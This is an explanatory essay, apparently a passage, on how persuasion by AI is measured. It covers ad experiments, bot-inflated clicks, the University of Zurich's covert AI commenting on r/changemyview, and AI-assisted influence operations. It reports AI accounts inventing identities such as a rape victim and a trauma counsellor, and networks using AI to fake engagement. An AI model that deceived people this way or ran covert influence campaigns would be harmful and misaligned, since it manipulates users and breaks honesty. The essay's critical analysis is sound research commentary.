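A small number of automated responses could also change the result. If the best human ad had an engagement rate of 1%, about one automated response for every 220 people (0.46%) would be enough. The experiment was adaptive, meaning that it used early results to decide which ads to show more, so a burst of automated clicks at the start could have influenced which ads people saw later.

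*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a large-scale test in which Meta compared advertisers using AdLlama, a model it had trained to improve engagement, with advertisers using an earlier model. The outcome was the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ads appeared. Because both groups used AI models, the test can show whether the new training helped, but not whether AI improves on human writers. Meta also counted the clicks itself, although it was testing its own product.

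Two papers report measurements taken outside the ad platform. For *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), researchers ran 2,000 ads on X, some made by pairs of people and some by a person working with AI. Each ad linked to a document on DocSend, a file-sharing service that records how much of a document a visitor views and for how long. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) apparently describes the same campaigns. It explains that the researchers didn't need a group that saw no ads, because they used unique links that nobody would visit without the ads.

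Unique links show that a visit came from the ad, but not that the visitor was a person, since a crawler can also find the link in the ad. Reading time helps distinguish people from crawlers, although a sandbox can also keep a page open. The researchers present the effects as conditional on X's delivery algorithm, so they don't claim to have isolated the effect of the ads' content.

The other experiment measured sales. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer used AI to write titles for the products it advertised on Google Shopping. Sales, the likelihood that a product sold and the value of customers' carts all fell slightly, but none of the declines was statistically significant. Of the outcomes in these tests, sales are the hardest for software to inflate, because few bots buy things and the retailer's sales records don't depend on how Google counts clicks.

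The most relevant recent result on political persuasion comes from a field experiment by Velez and colleagues that didn't involve ads or clicks. It measured people's views, which a link scanner can't affect, and found that covert AI persuasion hardly changed them. The result fits older research cited in the paper, including a review of 49 field experiments in which contact from election campaigns had minimal persuasive effects.

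### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers measured the share of AI comments that received one.

A delta is much better evidence of a human response than a click, because link scanners don't award deltas. But it can mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals, modified views, and mere concessions that the other side made good points. In an example in the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the poster thanks a commenter for raising factors he had ignored, but he may not have given up his opinion.

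The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments were based on the post alone. For personalised comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Comments | Received a delta | 95% interval | Tipping point against people |
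|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13 to 25% | 15.7% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12 to 23% | 14.5% |
| AI trained on past winners | 9.0% | 5 to 14% | 6.5% |
| People | 2.7% | 2 to 3% | |

Only the comparison among the three AI arms is randomised, and it shows no clear benefit from personalisation. The human figure comes from comments that forum members chose to write, many of them presumably hasty. The AI wrote 16 candidate comments for each post and submitted the one that another model ranked best. The draft paper also includes a fairer comparison, with individual users who wrote at least 30 comments in a year. The personalised AI did better than 99% of them, and better than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

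The AI accounts could also lie. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release and found that 43% claimed a personal or professional identity. Some of the AI accounts' advantage over people may therefore come from invented life stories, which most human commenters wouldn't use.

Another weakness is that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped posts that were later deleted. Deletion happens after the comment, so they were excluding posts based on a post-treatment variable. If the three arms were about equal in size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas, and if none of the deleted posts had produced one, the overall rate would be 6.6% instead of 14.6%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments,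 or 7.7%. Both 6.6% and 7.7% are still above the human rate of 2.7%, though the draft doesn't state whether the human rate also leaves out deleted posts.

### Whether the AI was persuading other bots

Alpert and Adams (2025) object in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the experiment had no controls for bots and may have tested whether language models can persuade other language models. Bots could have inflated the results only by posting opinions and then awarding deltas to the AI's replies.

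*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) ran a detector of AI-written text over posts and comments from 51 Reddit forums. On r/changemyview, the share of posts it flagged peaked at 3.45% in the third quarter of 2024, just before the experiment. The detection threshold was very strict, and a somewhat looser one doubled the estimates across Reddit. The same doubling would put the r/changemyview peak at about 7%.

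Even if bots wrote 7% of the posts, they couldn't account for the lead of the generic or personalised comments. To do that, about 15% of posts would have to come from automated accounts that always gave the AI a delta and never gave one to a person. For the third kind of comment the threshold is 6.5%, so bots could in theory explain its lead, but only if nearly all of them behaved that way. Many of the flagged posts probably came from people who had used a chatbot to write their own opinion. The detector may have missed a lot of AI text, but bots are a less serious problem for this experiment than the dropped posts and the human baseline.

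The draft also mentions that the accounts collected over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Any account can cast the votes that determine karma, so it is much weaker evidence than the deltas.

### Why the results were never published

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only in March 2025. In a public notice, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators wrote that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. AI accounts had posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The moderators also wrote that the ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

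Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the project yielded important insights at minimal risk. Researchers elsewhere disagreed strongly, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes one who called the experiment among the worst ethics violations she had ever seen. Reddit then announced legal demands. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

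The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The released comments aren't labelled by arm, so nobody outside the team can check the differences between arms.

### Engagement with influence operations

An influence operation is a covert campaign, often linked to a government, that uses fake accounts to sway opinion. Its operators don't run controlled tests, so outsiders often judge its success by engagement, meaning views, likes, replies and shares. Engagement is a poor measure because the operators can produce it themselves. The Decoder reports that in an early set of cases OpenAI disclosed, networks used AI to write replies to their own posts, and none attracted much real interaction.

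AI can inflate engagement without improving any messages, because it makes fake accounts cheaper to run. The ChatGPT accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Suppose an operator used to run 50 fake accounts that liked each of its posts, and a typical post got 90 likes. With AI, it runs 200 accounts that do the same, and a typical post gets 230 likes. Total likes have more than doubled, but likes from outsiders have fallen from 40 to 30.

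An AI company can't easily make this subtraction. It sees what the operators asked its model to write, but the social platform holds the records of who liked the posts. OpenAI's reports therefore rely partly on publicly visible engagement and partly on the Breakout Scale, a six-level rating of how far a campaign spreads beyond where it started. OpenAI put a China-linked campaign about US tariffs in the lowest category. Most of its posts got little or no engagement, and there was no sign that genuine accounts with large followings had spread the campaign's false claims about ChatGPT.

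A campaign can rank higher on the scale than its engagement counts suggest. Operation Trolling Stone, a Russia-linked campaign about an arrest in Argentina, used Facebook pages with only a few hundred followers and little interaction. But some of its articles appeared on regional Argentine news sites, and OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 4, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. A republished article can reach readers who never interact with the original page.

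High engagement doesn't show that AI caused the engagement either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes posts that were generated in the same batch, where some got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. OpenAI concludes that the use of AI probably wasn't the decisive factor.

### When engagement is informative

Low engagement is good evidence of failure because fake accounts can add likes and replies but can't remove real ones. The total is therefore an upper limit on how many people visibly responded. If a post has three likes, at most three people liked it, even if nobody knows who they were. These counts miss people who read without responding, so view counts and republication also matter.

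Fake engagement can also help a post reach more real people. Many platforms show popular posts to more users, so an operator's own 200 likes may put a post in front of thousands more people. An analyst is right to subtract those likes when counting responses, but may then underestimate how many people the campaign reached.

Comparing posts within one network is more useful than looking at their total likes. If the same 200 accounts like every post, they add the same number of likes to each, and a post with 5,000 likes has clearly reached accounts outside the network. As with automated clicks in a two-arm test, the comparison depends on the automated activity being equal, so it fails if the operators give their favourite posts extra help.

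The content of a reply can also help show whether a person read the post. If a long-established account argues with a specific claim, its owner has probably read the claim but may have rejected it, and mocking replies count as engagement just as supportive ones do. To measure persuasion, a platform would have to exclude the network's own accounts, report how many other users saw the posts, and compare those users' opinions with those of similar people who hadn't seen them.
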